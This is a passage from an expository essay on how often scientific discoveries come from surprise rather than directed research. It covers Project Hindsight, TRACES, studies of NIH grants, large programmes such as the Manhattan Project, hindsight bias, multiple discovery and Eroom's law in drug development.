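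The comparison is rough because a list of particles leaves out surprises about how particles behave, such as the 1998 discovery that neutrinos have mass. The list also leaves out failed predictions. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider, which found the Higgs boson, to also find a family of particles predicted by a theory called supersymmetry, but it has not found any.

The difference is probably real, though, and much of it comes from how many quantities can vary. All electrons are identical, and a few equations describe their behavior. A galaxy contains billions of stars, along with gas, dust, magnetic fields and usually a giant black hole, so even someone who knows all the relevant laws cannot work out everything it might do. Physicists can also design a collider to answer one or two questions, whereas hundreds of teams with different interests share a large telescope.

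Many early discoveries in particle physics were surprises. In 1936 physicists studying cosmic rays, fast particles from space, found the muon, a heavier relative of the electron that no theory required. In 1947 they found another unexpected family, the strange particles, also in cosmic rays. These discoveries fit Norris's claim about new ranges too, because cosmic rays produced collisions at energies that physicists' machines could not yet reach. Harwit regards surprise as a sign of an immature science, and by that standard particle physics matured in the 1970s, when theorists completed most of the Standard Model.

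Physicists may also miss some surprises because they discard most of their data. The Large Hadron Collider produces up to a billion collisions a second, and its computers keep only a tiny fraction, according to rules that people write in advance. Astronomers are starting to face the same problem. EMU's telescope produces about 70 petabytes of measurements a year. Its computers turn these into about 4 petabytes of images, then delete most of the measurements. Norris warns that the deleted data might have led to an unexpected discovery.

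## Directed research programmes and where their results fell

Governments mostly pay for research to solve particular problems, so they need to know how often the results apply to those problems. In *Unexpectedness in medical research*, Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024) trace the argument back to the 1940s, when Harley Kilgore, a senator from West Virginia, wanted the US government to direct science towards social and economic goals. Vannevar Bush, in his blueprint for postwar science policy, said that medical discoveries often came from "remote and unexpected sources". Researchers have tried to settle the question by counting since the 1960s, but the first two counts gave opposite answers.

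### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the mid-1960s the US Defense Department chose 20 military systems to study, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer and a transport plane. Teams of its scientists and engineers identified the components and techniques in each system that its predecessor had not used. They traced these back to "events", each consisting of a novel idea and the work that first tested it. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) reports 710 events, of which about 91% were technology and 9% were science. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science, which the project defined as research meant to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem.

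The project also compared results with spending. Between 1945 and 1963 the Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other agencies spent about $6 billion. If the source of the money had made no difference, nearly 40% of the events would have come from outside defence, but only about 5% did.

Many scientists attacked these conclusions. AIP's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* reported that federal programme officers also doubted whether the conclusions showed anything about the usefulness of basic research in general. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds such research, commissioned a study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder,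 magnetic ferrites and matrix isolation, a method of trapping unstable molecules in a frozen gas so that chemists can study them. About 70% of the events it traced were "non-mission" research, done for understanding without special regard for practical use.

Project Hindsight counted nothing from before 1945, whereas TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. Its history of ferrites, which early computers used as memory, begins with crystal chemistry in 1895, and most of the events in it happened before 1945. Non-mission research in TRACES peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation it led to. In Hindsight's data, some undirected research also took 20 years or more to reach a weapon, while directed basic research took about nine.

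The shorter period only partly explains the opposite answers, and the timing of the TRACES events gives a rough idea of how much. By 20 years before an innovation, 70% of its non-mission events had already happened, compared with 38% of its mission-oriented ones. Of every 100 events, 70 were non-mission, so a study of the last 20 years would find only 21 of them. It would find between 19 and 30 of the other 30, depending on how many were late development work. By ten years before an innovation, the percentages had risen to 85% and 62%.

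| Period covered | Non-mission share of TRACES events |
|---|---|
| Everything | 70% |
| Last 20 years before the innovation | 41–53% |
| Last 10 years before the innovation | 26–48% |

Even a ten-year limit would have left non-mission research with at least a quarter of the events, far more than 0.3%. The rest of the gap must come from other differences between the studies. By comparing each weapon with its predecessor, Hindsight left out all the knowledge that both had used, such as Newton's laws. Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project, acknowledged in the final report that people could hardly have invented the transistor without knowing the physics of electrons in solids. An improved missile may also need less new science than the first electron microscope did.

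The studies also classified research differently, and each reached a conclusion that suited its sponsor. A physicist's curiosity-driven work on crystals within a larger defence programme might count as directed research in Hindsight but as non-mission research in TRACES, where a separate team classified the events for each innovation.

### Comroe and Dripps

Two American medical researchers, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, did a similar study for medicine. They had doctors vote on the most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease, such as open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With the help of consultants, they then picked 529 papers essential to those advances. In 1976 they reported that 41% of the papers described research that had no clinical aim when it was done, and that 62% described basic research.

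These figures support directed research more than people usually suggest. Since 41% of the papers had no clinical aim, 59% had one. At least a fifth of the 529 papers must have been basic research with a clinical aim, because basic papers outnumbered those without a clinical aim by that much. Comroe and Dripps therefore showed that medicine needs basic research, but not that it mostly needs research without a medical purpose.

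Critics, including Smith (1987) in *Comroe and Dripps revisited*, have also faulted the method. Comroe and Dripps decided with their advisers which papers were essential, and another panel might have chosen others. A British team later tried to repeat the analysis for the care of newborn babies and concluded that the original method was neither repeatable nor reliable, and too weak to justify spending more on basic research. The team instead traced which papers cite which, and estimated that only 2% to 21% of the research behind clinical advances was basic.

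The lower estimate does not refute the higher one, because counting citations favours recent work, much as Hindsight's 1945 limit did. Doctors who write about a new treatment tend to cite recent clinical papers and seldom cite the older physiology that those papers rely on.

### Where the grant money went

Later researchers started with grants and traced what they produced, which avoided having to choose the advances themselves. Much of this work concerns the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where most institutes are responsible for particular diseases. NIH leaders have often resisted pressure to target diseases more tightly, arguing that research on one disease helps with others. Bhaven Sampat, an economist who studies science policy, objected that this was "a hypothesis, not a fact" (quoted in Jotwell) and set out to test it.

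A 2019 study by Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues measured how NIH funding affects patenting by drug and biotechnology companies. The NIH divides its budget among institutes and topics, so one of two equally good applications may get money while the other narrowly misses out. The team used these partly accidental differences to estimate the effect of extra funding, and found that another $10 million led to about 2.7 more company patents. More than half of the patents were outside the disease area of the institute that had funded the research.

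Aslan, Yaqub, Sampat and Daniele Rotolo looked at papers instead of patents. The NIH labels its grants with categories such as diseases and types of research, but not the resulting papers. So they trained software on the grants and used it to label the papers from 90,962 grants that began between 2008 and 2016, which gave them about 1.25 million grant-paper pairs. They called a category unexpected if it applied to the paper but not to the grant.

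| Measure | All categories | After grouping similar categories |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one unexpected category | 70% | 58% |
| Average share of a paper's categories that were unexpected | 40% | 33% |
| Papers with only unexpected categories | 13% | 11% |

Most papers therefore strayed from the grant's description in some way, but almost nine in ten also stayed at least partly on target. Kilgore and Bush could each have cited these results to support their views. When the team looked only at the top 1%, 5% or 10% of papers by citations, the results changed by 1.4% at most, so the influential papers were not unusually likely to stray.

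The NIH sometimes calls for research on a narrow topic and sets money aside for it. Such calls produced 2% of NIH grants in 1985 and more than 25% by 2015. The resulting papers were about 3 to 5 percentage points more likely than those from other grants to have an unexpected category, even after adjusting for the grant's size and number of categories. This is the most surprising finding, because one would expect targeted research to stay closer to its topic. On most of the measures, research on a specific disease strayed slightly less than other research. These differences are small, and the study cannot show what caused them.

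Another limitation is that the software detected changes of topic, which are not always "unexpected". A scientist with a cancer grant may have planned all along to publish something about diabetes. Two reviewers classified 38 grants and papers by hand, and their classifications matched the software's for 33 of them. This supports the software's judgement that the topic changed, but it doesn't show that anyone was surprised, and both Walpole's and Merton's definitions of serendipity require surprise.

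The papers also appeared on average 3.4 years after the grant began, which is too soon to show uses that take decades to emerge, as CRISPR's did. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* suggests a more direct test, in which funders would give some researchers ordinary grants and others the freedom to follow their results, then compare what the two groups produce.

### Three large programmes

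In January 1971 President Richard Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million for cancer research. He wanted to direct at cancer the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon". A resolution in Congress had already called for conquering cancer by 1976, the 200th anniversary of American independence. The comparison with the atomic bomb was misleading, because physicists knew far more about fission in 1942 than doctors knew about cancer in 1971.

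| Programme | Known at the start | Still missing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942 | Uranium-235 splits and releases neutrons that can split more of it; plutonium does the same | A way to make enough of either material, and a working bomb design | Uranium and plutonium bombs by 1945 |
| Human Genome Project, 1990 | How to read a few hundred letters of DNA at a time | Speed, lower costs and software to join the pieces | About 92% of the genome by 2003, two years early |
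| War on Cancer, 1971 | Surgery, radiation and drugs that cured a few rare cancers | What makes most cancers grow, and how to stop it | No general cure; the US death rate rose until 1991, then fell by about a third |

The discovery that made the Manhattan Project possible was a surprise. In 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons, expecting to make elements close to uranium in weight. They found barium, which is little more than half as heavy, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the nucleus had split. By the time the US Army took charge of the project in 1942, physicists could calculate much of what a bomb had to do. For example, if each split nucleus causes two more to split, about 80 doublings will split a kilogram of uranium in less than a microsecond.

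The project still met problems its leaders had not foreseen. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos found that plutonium made in a reactor contained atoms that split on their own too often for the planned bomb design, which fired one piece of plutonium into another. The bomb would have blown itself apart before much of the plutonium had reacted. The laboratory reorganised around a much harder design that used explosives to crush a ball of plutonium. That autumn the first large reactor at Hanford shut down because xenon, a product of the reaction, absorbed too many neutrons. The reactor recovered because cautious engineers had left room for a third more fuel than the physicists had asked for.

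The Manhattan Project could survive setbacks because it had paid for several approaches at once. It built plants that separated uranium in three ways, and reactors to make plutonium, at a total cost of about $2 billion. The US government's wartime medical research also concentrated on urgent practical problems, and contributed to the mass production of penicillin, blood substitutes and malaria treatments.

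The Human Genome Project depended less on new science, because Frederick Sanger had published a practical way to read DNA in 1977 and machines were automating it by the late 1980s. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. At 500 letters per reading, with each part read eight times to catch errors, the project needed about 50 million readings. Its leaders could calculate the cost per letter and track it as it fell.

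The planners of the Human Genome Project foresaw its aim and method, but they were less successful at predicting what the sequence would contain and how soon it would help patients. Many biologists had expected about 100,000 genes, but the sequence contained roughly 20,000 that code for proteins. In 2000 President Bill Clinton said that the genome would transform the treatment of most diseases, if not all. Researchers now use the sequence constantly, but most common diseases involve many genes with small effects, so new treatments came much more slowly than he had suggested.

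The War on Cancer had a much vaguer target, because "cancer" covers hundreds of diseases and nobody had yet found a mutated gene that caused any of them in people. One of its largest efforts was a search for viruses that cause human cancer, which turned up few because viruses cause only a minority of cases. But research on animal tumour viruses showed that cancer genes are altered versions of normal ones, which eventually led to drugs such as imatinib. Researchers also used methods from this field to identify HIV. Much of the later fall in cancer deaths came from people quitting smoking, along with earlier detection and better treatment, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the programme.

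### Does a directed programme need a known route?

The three programmes fit well with a rule people often draw from such comparisons, that directed research works when scientists already know the route and only engineering problems remain. The rule is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because a problem tends to look like engineering once a team has solved it. In 1939 Niels Bohr, one of the leading nuclear physicists, thought separating enough uranium for a bomb would mean turning the whole country into a factory. In 1970 many members of Congress thought cancer was nearly ready to be conquered.

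Project Hindsight offers better evidence, because it recorded what planners had believed at the time. Before work began on the Bullpup missile, the Lance missile and the C-141 transport plane, the Defense Department received assurances that the necessary science and technology already existed. The dates of the events show that these assurances were wrong. About 41% of the events for Lance happened after development had started, as did 60% of those for the Minuteman II missile. The final report attributes the error to engineers extrapolating too optimistically from what they had built before.

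Bullpup, Lance and the C-141 all went into service anyway, which suggests that a directed programme can fill some gaps in knowledge along the way. But Hindsight studied only systems that the military had developed, so it cannot show how often such gaps end a project. It also includes the first Polaris missile, whose designers avoided the problem by using surprisingly little new technology because their schedule was so tight.

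Such gaps seem to be a bigger obstacle in drug development. Cleary, Jackson and Ledley (2021) estimated when research on each drug's biological target had matured. Of the 232 products approved in the United States between 2010 and 2019 for which they could make this estimate, none was approved before that point. This fits the rule, but partly because a company working on a target adds to the research on it. Mature research does not guarantee success either. GlaxoSmithKline's 70 antibiotic screens used well-chosen targets and a standard method but yielded very little.

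Being able to measure progress may matter more than knowing how to reach the goal. Domagk's theory about dyes was mostly wrong, but he could see whether his mice survived. Physicists at Los Alamos could measure how fast neutrons multiplied, and genome researchers could count the DNA letters they had sequenced. Cancer researchers in 1971 relied heavily on tumours in mice, which often responded to drugs that did little for patients. HIV vaccine developers have had an even harder time, because they do not know which immune response would indicate, before a trial ends, that a vaccine works.

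Directed programmes also need a way to correct their own experts' mistakes. Isenson's teams examined several important scientific contributions from outside the circle of recognised authorities. In these cases, the researcher's peers knew about the idea but disagreed about its merit, and the researcher moved elsewhere and found new funding. The final report therefore recommended that every field of science and technology have more than one source of funding.

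## How stories of discovery distort the count

Most counts of surprise in science depend on what discoverers and later writers chose to tell. Accidents make good stories, which raises the apparent share of surprises. But that share is also lowered because scientists often leave accidents out of their papers, and because people who already know a result tend to think they could have guessed it.

### Ørsted's compass needle

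In 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted found that an electric current moves a nearby compass needle. In the popular story, he noticed this by chance while lecturing to students. *Scientific Creativity* (Simonton, 2021) lists electromagnetism among well-known discoveries that depended on an accident, along with penicillin, X-rays, ozone and the phonograph.

Ørsted had expected for years that electricity would act on a magnet. He believed that the forces of nature were related, and in an 1812 book he proposed a test for this effect. He later wrote that he had prepared the experiment before his 1820 lecture in Copenhagen but something stopped him from trying it, and that he decided during the lecture that it would probably work. The needle moved only slightly, and he waited about three months before trying again with a stronger battery. The story that he discovered the effect by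 accident comes largely from a letter written 37 years after the lecture by the Norwegian scientist Christopher Hansteen, who was working in Norway when Ørsted gave it.

Ørsted may have exaggerated his planning too, but he had published the 1812 proposal long before he knew the answer. He was less prepared for the direction of the force. The needle turned crosswise to the wire, whereas the forces known at the time pulled or pushed along the line between two objects.

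Simonton describes discoveries with numbers between 0 and 1, including *p*, the chance that the researcher would have come up with the idea at the start, and *v*, how much the researcher knew beforehand about whether it would work. He says that both are exactly zero in major serendipitous discoveries, but neither was zero for Ørsted. Simonton also sets *v* at zero for Fleming, arguing that nobody then knew moulds could act against bacteria, but Burdon-Sanderson had reported signs of this in 1870.

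*Serendipity and the History of the Philosophy of Science* says that popular collections favour stories such as Fleming's dish and August Kekulé's dream of a snake, which supposedly showed him that benzene is a ring. Kekulé told that story at a celebration in 1890, 25 years after he published the structure.

### What scientific papers leave out

In a 1963 radio talk, the biologist Peter Medawar asked whether the scientific paper was a fraud. He was criticizing how papers are organized, not accusing scientists of inventing results. Papers, he said, present the results first and discuss their meaning last, as if the researchers had gathered facts with no expectations. Medawar thought that scientists actually start with a guess, and that papers leave out where the guess came from. Readers therefore cannot tell whether an idea came from a theory, a hunch or an accident.

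Some researchers also present a surprise as something they had predicted. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr named this practice HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Leslie John and two colleagues asked about it in a survey of about 2,000 American psychologists, published in 2012. In the ordinary version, 27% admitted reporting an unexpected finding as predicted from the start, as did 35% of those given an extra incentive to answer honestly. The survey covered one field and does not show how many papers contain such claims.

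A study of highly cited papers gives a rough idea of how many accidents go unreported. In 1996, Juan Miguel Campanario studied 205 short commentaries from Citation Classics, a series in which scientists wrote about their own highly cited papers. He found that 17 (8.3%) mentioned chance or luck, as McCay-Peet and Wells (2017) report. They add that only 1–2% used the word "serendipity". Just five of the 17 original papers explained the accident or gave enough hints to work it out, so a search of the papers alone would have found those accidents in 2.4% of the 205.

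### Results that look obvious afterwards

Historians who ask whether people could have foreseen a discovery already know what happened, which makes it hard for them to judge fairly. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments on this problem, now called hindsight bias. In one, students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Fischhoff told four groups of students different outcomes and did not tell a fifth group how the war ended. He then asked all the students how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

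| Outcome | Average estimate without knowing the outcome | Average estimate when told this outcome had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Every outcome seemed more likely to the students who thought it had happened, by about 15 to 23 percentage points. In a later experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but their estimates were still too high.

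Two years later, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found a similar effect with descriptions of scientific experiments. People who had learned the first result were more confident that it would happen again than people who had considered it as one of two possibilities. The effect was smaller when people also had to explain how the opposite result could have happened.

A prediction written down before the result is much better evidence of foresight. Le Verrier's predicted position for Neptune and Hounsfield's 1968 funding proposal for CT both qualify. Most discoveries have no such record, so judgements about them are more open to hindsight bias.

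### Counts from 2% to 25%

Simonton reports that about 25% of scientific discoveries relied on chance in some significant way. The figure comes from a 2012 analysis of 100 discoveries by the philosopher Paul Thagard. He took them from *100 Greatest Science Discoveries of All Time*, a popular book by the professional storyteller Kendall Haven.

The largest count is in *Predictable serendipity* (A. Krauss, 2026), which examined more than 750 major discoveries and found reports of a serendipitous moment in about one in six. According to the blog post *Serendipity Revisited* (2026), the sample included all 533 discoveries that won Nobel Prizes from 1901 to 2022 and others from textbooks and lists of great scientists. *Serendipity in Scientific Research* (Ross, Copeland and Firestein, 2024) cites a 2016 survey that found a similar rate, 17%.

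| Count | Sample | Share involving chance |
|---|---|---|
| Campanario, from the original papers | 205 highly cited papers | 2.4% |
| Campanario, from the authors' commentaries | The same 205 papers | 8.3% |
| *Predictable serendipity* | More than 750 major discoveries | About 17% |
| 2016 survey | More than 3,000 researchers | 17% |
| Thagard | 100 discoveries from a popular book | About 25% |

Thagard's figure is three times the one from the commentaries. Small samples are unlikely to explain the gap, because the 95% confidence intervals are about 5–13% for Campanario and 17–34% for Thagard. But the samples also contain different kinds of work, so the gap is not a reliable measure of how much storytelling inflates the count. Many of the most-cited papers describe laboratory methods, such as a way to measure protein, which few people would call great discoveries. Campanario's first two figures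 are easier to compare, because they concern the same research.

Numbers can also change as people repeat them. Ross and colleagues attribute a rate of 33% to Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues, whose paper gives 24.1% for all drugs and 35.2% for cancer drugs.

### Recording laboratories at work

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar watched scientists work instead of relying on their memories. His team followed four molecular biology laboratories for a year, according to *Kevin Dunbar*, a summary of one of his talks. According to a magazine article quoted in Foresight Institute's *Learning from science*, he recorded meetings and read grant proposals, draft papers and notebooks. The scientists mostly used established techniques, yet more than 50% of their data was unexpected, and in some laboratories more than 75% was.

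These are shares of data, not of experiments or discoveries, and they come from a journalist's account of a few laboratories in one field. Even so, they suggest that surprise is routine in research. If half of all results are unexpected and the results are independent of one another, a project with five results has a 97% chance of including at least one surprise:

1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97

If even minor surprises count, almost any discovery would have one somewhere in its history. Ross and colleagues similarly warn that people can trace any discovery back to a moment of surprise. A count therefore has to set a minimum for how much the surprise mattered, and a lower minimum will produce a higher share of discoveries classed as surprises.

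Most unexpected data does not lead to a discovery. Dunbar said that researchers often spent a month on a project and then discarded all their data. They usually tried to explain an odd result by comparing it with a similar one and working out what had gone wrong. Laboratories that made little progress tended to compare only results from the same organism, such as two *E. coli* findings. *How real science labs work* (2014) draws on a 1995 chapter by Dunbar for its advice to laboratories, which includes using surprising results to generate new hypotheses.

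### Accidents and plans that left no story

Ross and colleagues say that stories of serendipity have a "publication bias" because people tell them only when they end well. In February 1890, for example, Arthur Goodspeed and the photographer William Jennings were photographing electric sparks in Philadelphia. Some unexposed plates with coins on top lay near a cathode-ray tube, and one later showed a round shadow that the two men couldn't explain. They put the plate away and understood it only in 1896, after Röntgen announced his discovery of X-rays. If nobody had discovered them, historians would have had no reason to mention the plate.

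Failed plans can also go unrecorded, since a company that abandons a drug project may publish little about it. Without these failures, it is hard to compare the success rates of planning and luck. Suppose scientists follow up 1,000 odd observations, of which 1% lead to a discovery, and run 100 planned projects, of which 10% do. Each approach produces ten discoveries, so half of all discoveries would be accidental, even though a planned project would be ten times as likely to lead to one as an odd observation.

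Nautilus' *Is discovery inevitable or serendipitous* argues that the most important discoveries are more likely than others to be serendipitous, because innovators are more willing to listen to the unexpected. Selective memory could create the same impression, since people retell the accidents that mattered most. In the study of NIH grants by Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, the most-cited papers were not unusually likely to stray from their grants' topics, which offers little support for Nautilus' claim.

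### Discoveries made more than once

Multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently reach the same result, can be used to test how much an accident mattered. If another group reached the result by a different path, the accident decided who made the discovery and when, but someone would probably have made it anyway. Alfred Prince's deliberate search for the hepatitis B virus is good evidence of this kind, because it did not depend on Blumberg's survey of blood proteins.

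Becquerel and Thompson both found radioactivity, but this is weaker evidence that someone would have found it around then anyway, because both were following up Röntgen's discovery of X-rays. Without that discovery, physicists might have found radioactivity later. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace likewise both credited Thomas Malthus's essay on population with helping them think of natural selection.

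Priority disputes make some of these histories less reliable. According to *Multiple discovery*, Isaac Newton wrote the Royal Society's report on whether he or Gottfried Leibniz had invented calculus first.

In 1961 Robert Merton reported on 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two independent discoverers and 51 had three. It is tempting to conclude that discoveries are inevitable once the time is right. But as the historian Derek de Solla Price pointed out in the 1960s, luck alone would also produce many multiples. Suppose that, over some period, an average of μ people independently make each possible discovery. If each success is a matter of luck, the chance that exactly *k* people make a particular one is

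P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

Under this formula, discoveries with three discoverers are μ/3 times as common as those with two. Merton's figures, 51 with three discoverers and 179 with two, give a μ of about 0.85. At that rate, about 43% of the possible discoveries would go unmade during the period, even though multiples would be common.

The formula fits only roughly. It predicts about two discoveries with five or more discoverers, but Merton found 17. Some discoveries must therefore have been much easier to make than others at the time, and those were probably close to inevitable.

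*Predictable serendipity* argues that new tools explain why several people can make the same lucky discovery. One of its examples is the first planet found outside the solar system, a giant that orbits a Sun-like star every four days. Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz in Geneva detected it with an advanced spectrograph and announced it in October 1995. An American team confirmed it within about a week, and by January had found two more planets in data it had been collecting for years. The team had not hurried to analyse the data because it expected giant planets to have much longer orbits.

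This supports the claim that other researchers with similar tools could have made the discovery, but not that they could have predicted what they would find. Both teams were looking for planets, and neither expected one with a four-day orbit. The study also starts with successful discoveries, so it cannot show how often a new tool reveals nothing important.

A lack of independent discoverers does not prove that a discovery depended on an accident. Once Fleming published his paper on penicillin in 1929, anyone who read it could no longer discover the drug independently, so nobody can know how long the next discovery would have taken.

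## Whether more experiments bring more surprises

Running more experiments may not bring more of the surprises that lead to discoveries, even though more than half of the data in the laboratories that Kevin Dunbar followed was unexpected. The drug industry has in effect tried this on a large scale. Between 1950 and 2010, its methods of making and testing compounds became far faster and cheaper, yet the cost of finding each new drug rose enormously.

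### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell, a drug industry analyst, and three colleagues compared the number of new drugs that American regulators approved with the industry's research spending. They found that the number per billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes the steady improvement of computer chips. Sixty years of halving every nine years amounts to a fall by a factor of

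2^(60/9) ≈ 102

so a dollar spent in 2010 produced about one-hundredth as many new drugs as a dollar spent in 1950.

The tools improved greatly over the same period. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s. The cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s.

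Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that American regulators approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010, while spending per drug kept growing. Eroom's law doesn't directly measure surprise, since a new drug can come from a plan or an accident, but it shows that companies could run far more tests without finding more drugs.

Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes. They named one the "better than the Beatles" problem, because a new drug has to improve on effective old ones that are now cheap, as if every new song had to compete with the Beatles' whole catalogue at a giveaway price. Another was the "cautious regulator", since regulators tightened the rules after each drug scandal from thalidomide onwards and rarely loosened them again. They also blamed a tendency to "throw money at it", which companies could afford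 because their past returns had been so good. The last cause was a bias towards basic research and brute force. Companies overestimated how much molecular biology and fast screening improved the odds that a compound would work in people, according to the paper.

Only the last of these concerns the experiments. The others would have raised the cost of each drug even if every laboratory test had been perfect, so Eroom's law alone cannot show that the extra tests were useless.

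The decline stopped around 2010. Approvals have roughly doubled since then, although the new drugs suit fewer patients on average because more of them treat rare diseases. Scannell's essay describes a modest upturn in drugs per dollar, but he told Lubroth more recently, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, that the figure had been roughly flat since 2010. About 90% of projects still fail when tested in people. He said the industry's returns had probably fallen below its cost of capital in recent years, though sales of GLP-1 drugs may have lifted them a little in the previous year or two.

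### A better test or more tests

Scannell and Bosley argue that a test's accuracy usually matters more than how many compounds it can handle. They measure accuracy by the correlation *r* between the test's ranking of compounds and a ranking by how much the compounds would help patients. The value of *r* is 1 if the two rankings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

A simple example shows why accuracy matters so much. Suppose a company tests N compounds and develops the one with the highest score. If the scores and the benefits both follow a normal distribution, then

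expected benefit = r × M(N)

where M(N) is the expected value of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. The benefit is in standard deviations above the average compound.

| Compounds tested | M(N) | Benefit if r = 0.3 | Benefit if r = 0.5 | Benefit if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.27 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 2.70 |
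| 100,000 | 4.38 | 1.32 | 2.19 | 3.07 |

With a correlation of 0.5, testing 100,000 compounds instead of 1,000 raises the expected benefit from 1.62 to 2.19. The gain disappears if the faster test has a correlation of only 0.37. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 does as much good as testing about 12 times as many compounds. A company that tests 100 compounds with a correlation of 0.7 can expect a better drug than one that tests 100,000 with a correlation of 0.3.

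Scannell and Bosley's own model estimates how often a compound that passes the test is good enough for approval. When good compounds are rare, they find that a change of 0.1 in the correlation can offset a tenfold or hundredfold change in the number tested. They suspect that most people in drug research would overlook a difference of 0.1 but be impressed by a tenfold increase in speed.

Running several mediocre tests in a row is a poor substitute for running one good one. In one simulation, a tenth of the candidates were good, and each test passed only those that scored in the top tenth. A single test whose scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the candidates' true quality found one good candidate for every 14 screened. Three successive tests with correlations of 0.6 found one for every 70, and a smaller share of the candidates they passed were good.

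This could explain Eroom's law if the tests in use have become less accurate on average, and Scannell and Bosley suggest why they might have. Animal tests of drugs for bacterial infections and high blood pressure accurately predicted the effects in people, so companies used them to find good drugs. Those drugs are now cheap generics, which leaves little reason to look for more. Research has moved to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, for which the laboratory tests are poor. Researchers can keep using a poor test for decades because it never leads them to a drug that would make the test unnecessary.

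The mathematics shows that a small loss of accuracy could have cancelled a large gain in speed, but it does not show that this happened. To measure properly how well a test's results correlate with results in people, researchers would need to know how a large number of the tested compounds fared in people, including compounds that the test rejected and nobody developed. GlaxoSmithKline's failed antibiotic screens only partly fit the explanation, because Pfizer did no better with a different mix of tests.

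### Why companies rarely pay for better tests

A company can patent a compound, but profiting from a better test is much harder. Cancer researchers told Scannell that they knew their tests were poor. If they paid for a better one and used it to find a new target, competitors would learn of the target from the first published results in patients and could make their own drugs against it.

Investors also find it hard to value a better test. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, imagine two similar drug companies whose candidates have passed each stage of research equally often in the past. One of them then invests in tools that make it unusually good at deciding which candidates to continue with. Scannell told Lubroth that the usual financial models have no way to represent this, because they include only the share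 of candidates that pass each stage. He and Mellnik split that share into two parts:

share that pass = (share that are good × chance that a good one passes) + (share that are bad × chance that a bad one passes)

Suppose 20% of the candidates at each of two companies are good. The first company passes 60% of its good candidates and 45% of its bad ones, while the second passes 96% of its good candidates and 36% of its bad ones. Both pass 48% of their candidates overall, but only 25% of the first company's surviving candidates are good, compared with 40% of the second's.

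According to the University of Oxford's *Better engine, worse compass*, Scannell and Bosley want health research funders to consider the "data pedigree" behind a proposal when they award grants. This might help with academic research, where Scannell thinks an exciting false result does more for a career than a dull but correct one.

### Whether planning crowded out luck

Another explanation for the decline is that planned drug discovery removed the chance observations that once supplied new kinds of drug. The psychiatrist Donald Klein argued this about antidepressants. Scannell and Bosley describe some mid-20th-century research as phenotypic screening in people. Doctors tried few compounds, knew little about how they worked and often ran weak trials, but they were watching the patients they wanted to help.

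Much of this argument is compatible with the one about accuracy. One patient's response is a very accurate guide to how others will respond, at least when the effect is large. By the formula above, testing 100 compounds with a correlation of 0.9 gives an expected benefit of 2.26, slightly more than testing 100,000 with a correlation of 0.5. Scannell and Bosley point out that doctors have only about 1,000 approved drug molecules to observe, yet still discover many new uses for them. Companies may therefore have lost some of their best evidence when they switched from testing compounds in patients to testing them on proteins. Scannell does not want to return to the 1950s, when doctors treated many patients as "experimental material".

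Genetics provides the best evidence that planning can also work better than it used to. Some people are born with a variant that weakens a protein, and their health shows roughly what blocking that protein with a lifelong drug would do. For example, people with variants that disable the gene *PCSK9* have low cholesterol and much less heart disease. Companies developed antibodies that block the PCSK9 protein, and the FDA approved two of them in 2015 for lowering cholesterol.

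Constantin (2025) reports in *Measuring Drug Target Success* that drugs whose targets have such genetic support are more than twice as likely to succeed in trials. In 2024 Eric Minikel and his colleagues estimated the ratio at 2.6. Part of the difference may be because geneticists have studied the best-understood diseases most closely. If 10% of drugs without genetic support succeed, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that 26% of drugs with it succeed and about three-quarters still fail.

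Scannell credits genetics with much of the improvement since 2010, because it lets researchers test drugs on patients who share the same underlying fault. It has helped less with common diseases that involve many genes, and he calls the results in psychiatry underwhelming. Genetic evidence mainly helps researchers predict whether a drug is likely to work for its intended use. Planned projects could therefore succeed more often while companies find fewer unexpected uses.

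### Volume, breadth and noticing

The number of useful surprises a laboratory finds depends partly on volume, the number of tests of the same kind it runs. It also depends on breadth, the variety of things its researchers test and measure, and on noticing, which means recognising that a result is odd and following it up.

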